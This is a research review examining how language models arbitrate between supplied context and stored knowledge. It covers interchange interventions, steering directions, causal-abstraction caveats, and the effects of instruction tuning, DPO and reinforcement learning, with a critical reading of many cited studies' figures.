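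Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts to change a single fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. As Wu and colleagues say, a direction trained this way may only return the source prompt's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

The two teams agree about the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, their direction flipped 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

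### How far the original experiments answer the objection

Minder and colleagues meet most of these standards. Their direction is in the residual stream, they trained it on many pairs, and it works on other questions and in models that were not trained on the task, so overfitting is unlikely. Their early experiments also showed that swapping the whole residual stream after layer 16 switches the intent, so the information is present there.

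Training selected the direction u only for its effect on the answer, so it would have selected a direction that acts through a dormant route if that helped. In the tiny network, the misleading coordinate follows the input perfectly and every swap succeeds. Successful swaps and the 0.908 correlation between the coordinate gap and accuracy therefore can't rule out that u is misleading. Transfer between versions of Llama can't rule this out either, because the versions started from related weights and may share the same dormant route.

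Tracing which heads write to u and which later heads depend on it would give better evidence. Minder and colleagues traced the intent to attention layers 12 to 16, but that result concerns the layers' whole outputs, not u specifically.

### When any network matches any algorithm

The training method comes from causal abstraction, a framework in which a network counts as implementing an algorithm, such as "read the intent, then give the matching answer", if swapping the algorithm's variables between runs changes the network's output as predicted. Making these swaps requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Most researchers use linear maps, such as the coordinate h · u, but the definition also allows nonlinear ones.

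Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can take any form, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. These include that different inputs produce different activations and that some activation leads to each possible output.

For example, a lookup table can list the France prompt's activation with the label "use the context", because each prompt has its own activation. If the researcher changes the label to "use prior knowledge", the table can supply any activation that makes the later layers output Paris. The swap then works as predicted only because the table contains the right answer.

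Experiments confirm that this can happen. With flexible maps, untrained language models with random weights matched an algorithm for the task about Mary and John on 100% of swaps. The smallest Pythia models also matched it, although they can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the simplicity of the map is some evidence of what a model has learned.

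Minder and colleagues' result is nontrivial despite the proof, because their map is linear, has only 4,096 numbers, and has to work on prompts that weren't used in training. But the proof means that a successful swap supports their explanation only together with an assumption about how networks store information. A failed swap is ambiguous for the same reason. Llama's direction works poorly in the fine-tuned base models, but those models might still represent the intent in a non-linear form.

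### The same claim as fact and as rumour

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, test more directly whether the unedited model uses the direction. They present the same false claim with high authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or low authority ("There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple"), then ask what colour grass is and compare the model's scores for 12 colours. In Qwen2.5 7B, the context answer scores highest about 90% of the time with high authority and 14% with low authority. None of the models was fine-tuned for the task.

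The authority direction is estimated from prompts where the context and the model's memory agree, for example where both support the answer "green". At each layer, it is the difference between the mean last-token activations for high- and low-authority prompts. The answer is the same in both groups, so the difference can't simply reflect which source the model followed.

This also avoids the specific problem that Makelov and colleagues describe, because a dormant part doesn't vary between the prompts and so cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. In the tiny network, the difference between the activations for inputs of 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4), so the dormant second unit contributes nothing. The problem could still occur here, because a part that varies in the agreement prompts might be dormant in the conflict prompts.

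Steering along the authority direction strongly affected whether the model answered from the context. At layer 21 of Qwen, adding four times the average difference to low-authority prompts raised the rate of context answers from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times the difference from high-authority prompts lowered the rate from 90% to 6%. A random vector of the same length had a much smaller effect.

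A steering result can still be misleading about what the direction represents. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from questions where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. Steering shifted the score by 3.00 towards the original target letter and by 0.33 away from the intended meaning. The direction had mostly encoded the letter, although on another dataset the meaning had the larger effect.

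Shih and colleagues checked for a similar problem by measuring the effect on all 12 colours. The colour named in the context received the largest boost in 76% of cases, so the direction doesn't just favour one colour. Directions based on source credibility, cited evidence or consensus also worked on each other's prompts, in both Qwen and Llama. However, making a first-person statement more confident, from "I might be wrong" to "I am certain", changed Qwen's answers by only about one percentage point.

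### What the 68% means

To test whether the unedited model uses the authority direction, Shih and colleagues swap coordinates along it between high- and low-authority prompts that make the same false claim. They replace the low-authority prompt's coordinate with that of its high-authority partner at eight layers, from layer 10 to layer 24 in Qwen and Llama, and also do the reverse. All the inserted values come from unedited runs.

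Let p_H and p_L be the normal rates of context answers with high and low authority. Let p_L←H be the low-authority rate after inserting high-authority coordinates, and p_H←L the high-authority rate after the opposite swap. The study measures

gap closure = [(p_L←H − p_L) + (p_H − p_H←L)] / (p_H − p_L).

The formula adds the effects of two swaps but divides by the gap only once. With normal rates of 90% and 14%, the gap is 76 points. If the swaps carried the whole effect of authority, they would raise the low rate by 76 points and lower the high rate by 76 points, giving a score of 152/76, or 200%.

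Qwen's score of 68% therefore means that an average swap produced about 34% of the effect. With the rates above, and assuming swaps have equal effects both ways, the low rate would rise from 14% to 40% and the high rate would fall from 90% to 64%.

| Model | Reported gap closure (%) | 95% confidence interval (%) | Average effect per swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68 | 61–75 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 48–64 | 28 |
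| OLMo 2 7B | 30 | 25–37 | 15 |

In their abstract, Shih and colleagues report that the swaps reproduce 30–68% of the shift caused by authority, which is easy to misread as up to two-thirds. They do explain that their mediation index, which averages the two effects, is half of the gap closure, and they give the index as 0.35 for Qwen.

A third of the effect is a substantial contribution from one direction per layer. The rest may depend on other directions or on unedited layers. The swaps change activations only at the last token, so later attention heads can still get information directly from words such as "definitely" and "rumor".

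### How specific is the effect to authority?

Swapping along random directions closed almost none of the gap. This is a weak control, because two prompts barely differ along a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the swap changes very little.

Shih and colleagues therefore built harder controls from real activations. One kind uses the difference between two activations, with the authority part removed. In Qwen, the best of these had a mediation index of 0.049, about a seventh of the authority direction's 0.35. (Their results table gives a factor of 18 instead of 7.) The authority direction exceeded the best such control by a factor of 2.9 in Llama and 2.2 in OLMo.

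The other kind of control is a random mixture that gives more weight to the directions in which activations vary most. The authority direction had 7 times the effect of the best of these in Qwen, but only 1.2 times the effect in Llama and a marginally larger effect in OLMo. If the Llama figure also refers to the best control, that control closed about 47% of the gap, compared with 56% for the authority direction. So the evidence that the effect is specific to authority is good for Qwen and weak for the other two models.

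In Qwen, using more directions carried more of the effect. The average effect per swap, where 100% is the complete effect, rose from 33% with one direction to 69% with two, 76% with three and 84% with four. The experiment used 36 subjects, such as grass, to find the directions and 24 new ones to test them.

The added directions were not specific to authority. Shih and colleagues shuffled the authority labels 99 times and rebuilt the sets of directions each time. With two directions, all 99 shuffled sets did at least as well as the real one, and with four, 66 did. This may be partly because each added direction copies more of the other prompt's activation, and copying the whole activation would transfer the authority signal however the labels were assigned. The result for one direction on new subjects still shows that the original effect wasn't limited to the subjects used to estimate the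 direction.

### Moving directions and values between tasks

In a second task, Shih and colleagues asked Qwen what objects are made of, using answers that didn't overlap with the colours. They estimated authority directions for each task and tried both sets on both tasks. The swapped values always came from the task being tested. The table gives gap closure, where 200% is complete closure.

| Directions estimated from | Tested on colours (%) | Tested on materials (%) |
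|---|---|---|
| Colours | 73.6 | 8.5 |
| Materials | 21.4 | 57.4 |

The colour directions closed only 9% of the gap for materials, compared with 57% for the materials' own directions. The best control closed 4%. Transfer in the other direction was better, at 21%, but still well below the 74% for the colours' own directions. (This is slightly different from the 68% above because it comes from a separate analysis.)

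The next test kept the material directions but inserted coordinates measured on colour prompts. For example, a question about an object's material could receive the coordinate from a prompt saying grass is definitely purple. This closed 68% of the gap, or about 34% per swap. Breaking the link between the inserted values and authority reduced that to 8%.

Replacing the individual values with the average colour value for high or low authority closed 70% of the gap, so a typical high or low value was enough. This makes the result less impressive than it first appears, since the experiment is close to ordinary steering along the material direction, with a strength from the natural range. Shih and colleagues rescaled the colour values to fit the material task, but the unscaled values worked about as well, closing 76%. Authority coordinates therefore seem to have similar sizes in the two tasks,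 even though the directions differ. This part is exploratory because Shih and colleagues chose which comparisons to report from a much larger set after seeing the original result.

### Perfect decoding, almost no effect

In another experiment, Shih and colleagues estimated authority directions from facts about states and tested them on facts about countries, and vice versa. When given a random pair of one high-authority and one low-authority prompt, the coordinate identified the high-authority prompt at least 99.5% of the time.

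Editing along these directions had almost no effect. Authority changed the rate of context answers by 45.4 percentage points for countries and 49.2 for states, but the largest effect of a swap at any single layer was 1.4 points for countries and 3.8 for states.

This shows that being able to decode information from the model doesn't guarantee that the information influences its answers. It doesn't show that the model doesn't use authority directions on these facts, because the directions came from the other set of facts and the swaps changed only one layer at a time. Single-layer swaps had smaller effects in the colour task too. Shih and colleagues list repeated swaps in the state and country tasks as an open question.

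Adding redundant sentences to the prompt also made the model's answers depend much less on the difference in authority. Statements that each entity was itself, plus an instruction to output each candidate answer unchanged, cut the authority gap to 12 points for countries and 7 for states. The prompts' coordinates kept at least 90% of their separation, so the model still represented the difference almost as clearly.

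Other measurements of unedited runs have the same limitation. *Simulated Adoption* (2026) examines whether a false context suppresses the stored answer by weakening its signal or by turning the activation away from it. To illustrate turning, suppose the activation is (3, 0) and the stored answer's direction is (1, 0). If the context adds (0, 4), the activation becomes (3, 4). Its first entry is still 3, but its cosine similarity with the answer's direction falls from 1 to 0.6.

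The study splits changes in the residual stream into changes in length and angle, and compares each with the fall in the right answer's score. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* cites Zhang and Lin (2026) for the view that turning the residual stream may matter more than weakening it, and chooses its steering layer on that basis. But a correlation between angle and score can't show that the change in angle caused the lower score. Testing that would require an intervention that changes the angle while keeping the length fixed.

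### Why steering can transfer when natural values don't

Steering directions often work on new tasks. Lou and colleagues' direction, for example, improved scores on all seven of their other tasks. This is compatible with the 9% result for colour directions on materials, because a researcher who steers can choose the strength, while a natural swap is limited to the differences that already exist between prompts.

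Suppose high- and low-authority prompts about materials differ by 4 units along the material direction, and the colour direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with it. These prompts then differ by only 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 units along the colour direction. Adding 1.2 units along the colour direction moves the activation by 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 units along the material direction, which is 9% of the original difference. In this simple case, the natural swap reproduces a share of the original difference equal to the square of the cosine similarity.

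A researcher could instead add 12 units along the colour direction. This would move the activation by 3.6 units along the material direction, or 90% of the original difference. So a direction can steer a new task well even if it overlaps only slightly with the direction the model normally uses for that task. Minder and colleagues also steered with values well outside the natural range, using settings of ±6 for Llama.

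### Authority is not the same as intent

Shih and colleagues' results don't directly show whether the model uses Minder and colleagues' direction. "Ignore the context" specifies which source to use, however convincing the context is, whereas "There is an unverified rumor" only describes the claim and leaves the choice of source open. Reporting a rumour, like reporting what someone's brother believes, doesn't assert the claim, so "green" is an acceptable answer. The authority direction might therefore represent how strongly the prompt asserts a claim, which would be only one influence on the choice of source.

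Both studies edited the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at layer 16, so researchers could test how their two directions are related. They could measure the angle between the directions, then swap natural coordinates along u between the "definitely" and "rumor" prompts. If u controls the choice of source in general, the swap should change some answers even though neither prompt includes an instruction about which source to use.

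## How training changes the balance

An untrained network can't recall stored facts or copy from its prompt. Training has to produce both abilities, along with a tendency to prefer one source when the two disagree. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied which features of training text produce this tendency. They trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people.

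### Repetition, errors and rare facts

Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university and a subject of study. During training, Kim and colleagues regularly tested whether the model could recall these facts, whether it could read facts about new people from the prompt, and which answer it gave when the two sources conflicted.

When each training document stated a fact only once, the model learned to recall facts but not to use the prompt, so it always gave the prior answer. The researchers then wrote documents with two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in random order, so that a model could predict a person's birth city in the second paragraph by copying it from the first. The model trained on these documents learned to copy before it learned to recall. In a conflict it consistently gave the context answer, although without context it gave the prior answer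 with near certainty.

A few errors in the documents reversed this. Kim and colleagues replaced 1% of the facts in the earlier paragraphs with wrong ones, so copying was right only about 99% of the time. The fully trained model gave the right answer from memory an average probability of 99.7%. The model preferred the context early in training, when its recall was poor, and shifted to answering from memory as its recall improved.

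By the end of training, this model had also become bad at using facts from the prompt. It got only 31.5% of them right for new people, perhaps because it had stopped using the parts of the network that copy. Making some people much more common than others in the training data, with frequency proportional to 1/rank, raised this to 84.0%. A model recalls facts about rare people poorly, so copying stays useful for them. When the prompt conflicted with prior knowledge, the model now answered from prior knowledge for the most common 5% of people and from the prompt for the rarest 5%. Uneven frequencies without any errors didn't produce this pattern, and with 10% errors, accuracy on new people fell to 57.4%.

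The training text also affected how easily the researchers could shift the choice after training. They scaled the attention heads that contribute most to using the context, then tested prompts that contradicted what the model had learned about people who appeared often in the training text. In the model trained without errors, switching these heads off cut the share of answers that followed the context from 69.5% to 7%. In the model trained with 1% errors, doubling the heads' output raised that share only from 1.75% to 17.5%.

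Early checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, two model families trained on real text, preferred false capitals given in the prompt, and later checkpoints moved towards the true ones. The larger Pythia models moved further. This fits the small experiments, but it doesn't show that errors in web text cause the shift, since nobody varied the errors in those models' training data.

### Context reliance rises, then falls

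Kim and colleagues also compared two base models with versions tuned on Tulu, a collection of instructions with example answers. When the prompt contradicted what a model had learned about a capital, the share of answers that followed prior knowledge fell from 86.8% to 18.3% for Pythia 6.9B and from 55.1% to 21.4% for OLMo 7B after tuning. Instruction tuning appears to make models rely more on context, but these before-and-after comparisons don't show how that reliance changes during tuning.

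Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested models throughout instruction tuning. When they tuned Llama 2 7B on Tulu, the share of conflicts in which it answered from the context rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. Its scores on standard tests of maths, knowledge and reading kept improving long after that share began to fall. The same rise and fall appeared in Pythia and Mistral models and with two other instruction datasets.

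These results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' comparison, because Llama still ended slightly above where it started. If developers stop training at different points on such a curve, the results may also help explain why Fouilhé and colleagues found no consistent difference between base models and their further-trained versions.

Goyal and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The peak often came well before the model had seen all the training data once, so the fall isn't ordinary overfitting. Removing every example that mentioned a country or capital didn't prevent a fall on questions about capitals. Keeping only the examples that came with a context, about 30% of the Alpaca instruction dataset, didn't prevent it either.

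A shortage of training examples that depend on user-supplied text does not seem to fully explain the fall in reliance on context, because Goyal and colleagues' context-only training did not prevent it. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that such examples are rare in three instruction datasets, and suggests that models therefore learn to give the user's text less weight. Marking these examples with a special token helped models use the text when the token was present.

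Goyal and colleagues' explanation is that the model doesn't need the context in many training examples. If a passage says that Einstein loved playing the violin and the question asks which instrument Einstein played, the model may be able to answer without the passage. If the passage is about someone called Emmy, the model needs it. They call examples of this second kind context-critical. When they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could most easily predict without the context, context reliance barely fell during training.

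To explain the timing, they analysed a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its answer scores are a weighted sum,

scores = a_c · v(context) + a_s · v(subject) + a_r · v(relation),

where each v is the contribution of one part of the prompt and each a is the attention it receives. In ordinary training, an example's push on the score of its right answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer.

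Suppose p starts at 0.1 for Emmy and 0.7 for Einstein. The pushes are 0.9 and 0.3, so Emmy's is larger and attention moves to the context. Once the model uses the context well, p might be 0.95 for Emmy and 0.85 for Einstein, which makes the pushes 0.05 and 0.15. Attending to the name "Einstein" can still improve the Einstein answer, so attention moves back to the subject. After this shift, the model will also attend more to "France" when the prompt gives its capital as London.

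The proof covers only two training steps in this simplified model, so the filtering experiment is better evidence for the explanation. In Llama, average attention to the context rose and fell during tuning, but Goyal and colleagues don't claim that this caused the change in answers.

Expanding the Alpaca fine-tuning data by 10% with passages whose answers had been swapped improved context-following on false biographies, but not on familiar sayings with new endings. It also cut accuracy on SQuAD, a reading test with true passages, from 76% to 62%.

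Training with context can instead make a model rely more on supplied text and less on stored knowledge, as *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* reports. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), more context during tuning improved Qwen3 models' accuracy when they had supporting passages, but generally reduced it when passages were missing or wrong. Goyal and colleagues' account would predict this if the added passages mostly contained facts the models didn't know.

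### Training on pairs of answers

Instruction tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Many developers then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For a prompt x, a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · log[ p(w | x) / p₀(w | x) ] − β · log[ p(l | x) / p₀(l | x) ] ).

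Here p is the probability from the model being trained, p₀ is the probability from the model before DPO, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in p relative to p₀.

If the chosen answer is London and the rejected one is Paris, the loss starts at −log σ(0), or about 0.69. Suppose training raises the probability of London from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers that of Paris from 0.8 to 0.2. With β = 0.5, the value inside σ becomes 0.5 × (1.39 + 1.39) = 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.22.

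Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used this kind of pair in *Context-DPO*. They took facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, had GPT-4 write a passage for each, and replaced the answer in the passage with a false one. The reasoning in the chosen response is based on the altered passage, and the reasoning in the rejected response is based on the real facts. In one example, the altered passage describes the footballer Bobby Moore as American and Željko Komšić as the US president. The question is who leads Moore's country, and the chosen response gives Komšić as the answer, while the rejected one gives Charles III.

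The table shows how often models gave the context answer on ConFiQA, the dataset they built this way.

| Model | Before (%) | Supervised tuning (%) | DPO (%) | Before, several false facts (%) | DPO, several false facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 63.2 | 92.3 | 38.8 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 36.9 | 69.7 | 21.7 | 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 | 14.1 | 46.7 |
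| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 | 10.0 | 54.9 |

Bi and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches context-following much better than supervised tuning on the faithful responses alone. The gains from DPO are large, but supervised tuning changed Mistral's result by only 0.1 points, which suggests that it hardly altered the model. The difference may therefore be due more to how hard they trained than to the method.

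They also report that DPO didn't harm factual answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, no score fell by more than about 2.2 points. But the questions in that test come without context, so it doesn't measure whether the models became easier to mislead with a false passage, which the training rewarded.

With other pairs, DPO can make models less faithful to a source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines general alignment training, where answers are chosen for being harmless and helpful. In some pairs, the rejected answer is a faithful summary of a source that makes objectionable claims, and it is rejected because of those claims. In a training run without safety data, supervised tuning added 8.7 percentage points to the study's measure of unfaithfulness, and DPO added another 11.5. DPO's effect on context sensitivity therefore depends on which answers the developers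 mark as chosen.

### Which contexts models learn to follow

Training also changes which passages a model follows. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) measured this in Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They looked at features such as a passage's length, its fluency and how many words it shares with the question.

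Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen passage the model used correctly has a higher value for some feature than a randomly chosen passage it didn't. Suppose a model used passages with word-overlap scores of 0.3 and 0.5 and ignored passages with scores of 0.1 and 0.4. The used passage scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 means the feature makes no difference.

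Supervised tuning increased all the models' preference for passages that were shorter, more fluent and closer in wording to the question. (The abstract mentions "high length", but the results show a growing preference for short passages.) Wangsajaya and colleagues call these features shortcuts because accuracy didn't improve as the preferences grew. "The capital of France is London" is also short and fluent, and it repeats most of the question.

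DPO largely undid these preferences in Llama 3.2 1B, but in Llama 3.1 8B it strengthened the preference for passages that resemble the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute the difference to the preference data. In the 8B model's data, the chosen texts overlapped with the question by 0.031 more than the rejected ones on average, compared with 0.008 in the 1B model's data. They recommend balancing such features between chosen and rejected texts.

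That is sensible advice, but the evidence for the cause is weak. The two models differ in size as well as data. The overlap difference is also positive in both datasets, even though DPO had opposite effects. The pattern was less consistent on DRUID, a set of real claims with retrieved evidence, than on the two sets of questions with false contexts.

The last training stage for these models was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model generates answers and receives a reward when an automatic check finds them correct. This stage mostly preserved the preferences the models had after DPO.

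### Nine recipes from one starting model

These studies used different models and tests, so their training methods are hard to compare. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained nine versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct and repeated the most important comparisons on larger Qwen models and on Llama and Phi.

Their main test has two passes. In the first, the starting model completes facts from CounterFact without any context. Gupta and Gupta keep the 1,089 facts that it gets right and use the same set for every trained version. In the second pass, a false statement comes before each unfinished sentence, as in "The capital of France is London. The capital of France is". They then calculate

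update rate = context answers / (context answers + prior answers).

This is one minus the memorisation ratio that Longpre and colleagues used.

Five of the nine recipes used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model generated eight answers, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. Four of these recipes used ordinary questions with supporting documents. The fifth used prompts that contradicted the model's prior knowledge and rewarded the answer given in the context.

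| Version | Update rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.8 |
| GRPO, reward for the right answer | 56.9 |
| GRPO, same reward, prompt stresses the evidence | 59.5 |
| GRPO, extra reward for citing documents | 56.3 |
| GRPO, extra reward when the context makes the answer more likely | 57.7 |
| GRPO on conflicts | 56.6 |
| Supervised, no conflicts | 58.3 |
| Supervised, mix of conflicting, ordinary and irrelevant contexts | 60.2 |
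| Supervised, 78% conflicts | 62.0 |
| DPO on ConFiQA pairs | 64.6 |

Gupta and Gupta repeated several training recipes four times each. Plain GRPO raised the rate by 0.6 points on average and the version that stressed evidence raised it by 1.7, but neither gain was clearly different from zero. Supervised tuning on conflicts raised it by 6.3 points, 4.4 more than the same kind of tuning without conflicts. DPO raised it by 9.2 points.

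DPO's effect was much larger on ConFiQA, the dataset that supplied its training pairs.

| Model | ConFiQA update rate before (%) | After DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.6 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.2 | 96.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.6 | 96.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.2 | 98.0 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 58.6 | 94.2 |

With DPO, the 1.5B model gained about 38 points on ConFiQA, 9 on CounterFact and only 3 on FaithEval. Much of the gain seems specific to prompts like those in the DPO training data, which is consistent with what Goyal and colleagues found when they added swapped passages.

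Differences in training may also have affected the ranking of methods. DPO used three passes over 4,500 pairs, while supervised tuning used two passes over 1,500 examples. Gupta and Gupta say they compare complete recipes, in which the data and amount of training vary along with the method.

### Why reinforcement learning did so little

On the ordinary questions, the plain version of GRPO raised the score it rewarded, overlap with the right answer, from 44.2% to 56.3%. But when the documents are correct, the context and the model's memory often support the same answer, so this reward does little to train the model to favour one over the other.

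That doesn't explain why GRPO on conflicts gained only 0.8 points, a result from a single run. Gupta and Gupta considered whether the model rarely generated the context answer in training, so there was nothing to reward. They first gave it a short round of supervised tuning. The share of prompts where at least one of eight answers was the context answer rose from 38.0% to 45.3%, but GRPO then added only another 0.1 points to the update rate.

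This was a weak test, as the researchers acknowledge. GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when all eight answers receive the same reward, and that still happened for about 62% of the training prompts after the extra tuning.

Reinforcement learning can shift the balance under other conditions. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B to resist wrong passages. When half of the training prompts contained wrong passages, accuracy on questions with a wrong passage rose from 13.5% to 26.9% under ordinary GRPO and to 43.9% under the study's own method. Accuracy with correct passages also improved. When only 1% of the training prompts contained wrong passages, the two methods reached 14.3% and 17.3%. A 1% error rate was enough to reverse the preference in Kim and colleagues' small models, but those models were trained from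 scratch and saw the errors throughout training.

### Existing machinery or new?

Gupta and Gupta then asked whether the successful recipes had built something new inside the model or strengthened what was already there. For the starting model and six versions trained with different recipes, they switched off each of the 336 attention heads in turn and listed the eight that mattered most for choosing the context answer. Every trained version shared seven or eight of its top heads with the starting model, while two random lists would share about 0.2 on average.

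Removing these eight heads reversed the model's preference in 84.3% of conflicts but in only 0.8% of comparable recall questions, and none of them ranked among the top eight for recall, so they aren't important for every task. The two GRPO versions also shared all eight heads, although they had barely improved. The overlap therefore shows that training left this set of heads in place, but not that the heads produced the gains.

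Gupta and Gupta estimated a direction before any of the training by taking the difference in mean activations, at the last token after layer 21, between questions the starting model had answered from the context and questions it had answered from memory. Directions calculated the same way in four trained versions had cosine similarities of 0.915 to 0.984 with this one. During DPO, the model made about 90% of its gain on ConFiQA in the first fifth of training, and the similarity was at least 0.968 at every checkpoint they measured. However, fine-tuning may leave many directions in a model nearly unchanged, so the similarity alone is weak evidence that DPO works through this direction.

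Gupta and Gupta therefore changed the activations along the original direction. In these tests, they measured the percentage of known ConFiQA questions on which the model gave the context answer rather than the prior one.

| Model | Edit | Original direction (%) | Random direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Add 20 | 56.9 | 46.0 |
| After DPO | Subtract 50 | 42.5 | 70.1 |
| After supervised tuning on conflicts | Subtract 50 | 26.7 | 67.2 |

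Subtracting the direction clearly suppressed context answers in the trained models. Subtraction also worked after DPO in larger Qwen models, and in Llama at layer 15 but not layer 21. Gupta and Gupta conclude that the gains depend largely on mechanisms the starting model already had.

The subtraction may show less than that. The unedited starting model gave context answers to 46.7% of these questions, so the subtraction pushed both trained models below the level where training began. An edit that suppresses context answers in general would do this whether or not training had strengthened the direction. A more informative test would set the DPO model's coordinate along the direction, on each prompt, to the starting model's coordinate on the same prompt. If the gain depends on the direction, this much smaller edit should remove most of it.

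Adding the direction to the starting model avoids this problem, because it tests whether the direction can produce the gain. With a strength of 20, context answers rose from 46.7% to 56.9%, compared with 75.9% after DPO. The share of DPO's gain recovered is

(56.9 − 46.7) / (75.9 − 46.7) = 10.2/29.2 ≈ 35%.

A strength of 30 recovered 40%, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the edited and unedited models' next-token probabilities was 0.170, above the limit of 0.1 that Gupta and Gupta had taken from earlier work. At a strength of 20, the divergence was 0.076, scores on two general tests stayed within about one standard error, and the model recalled facts without context about as well as before.

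The 35% figure comes from only 137 questions, so the gain of 10.2 points means about 14 more context answers. Attributing the passage to someone called Bob and asking for the answer "in Bob's opinion" raised the rate to 55.5%, nearly as high as adding the direction did. DPO produced a far higher rate than either, and adding this direction at one layer didn't reproduce most of DPO's gain.

A second direction may account for part of the rest. Gupta and Gupta calculated one from whether a context was present, and its cosine similarity with the original was only 0.146. In three of four tests, steering along one direction still worked when they removed the other from the activations. This supports what Lou and colleagues' controls suggested, that detecting a passage and following it are partly separate inside the network.

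### What the word-matching test misses

Gupta and Gupta score a reply by checking which answer's words appear in it, which can mislead when a reply begins with Paris and mentions London later, or names London without endorsing it. A larger model judged 400 replies and agreed only moderately with the word test (kappa 0.507, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One of the researchers labelled 100 replies without seeing either verdict and agreed with the judge on 78 and the word test on 53, though they had deliberately included many disputed cases.

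The main DPO result holds up under this check. According to the judge, context answers rose from 45% to 61% on CounterFact and from 46% to 70% on ConFiQA, which still leaves 30% of ConFiQA replies without the context answer. The update rate of 96% leaves out replies that match neither answer, so it shows only that the DPO model rarely gave the prior answer. The researchers checked only the DPO comparison this way, so the results for GRPO and supervised tuning depend on the word test alone.

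All the models in the study have 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers ran each steering test on a single trained copy. They point out that a stable direction and a stable set of heads don't rule out new computation elsewhere in the network.

"Pre-existing" also means only that the direction was there before the later training. The starting model was already an instruct model, so its earlier instruction tuning could have created the direction. Minder and colleagues' direction also works in base models given only a few examples, which suggests that it originates before instruction tuning, but they tested other model families. A direct test would be to estimate the direction in the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B and add it to the instruct model.
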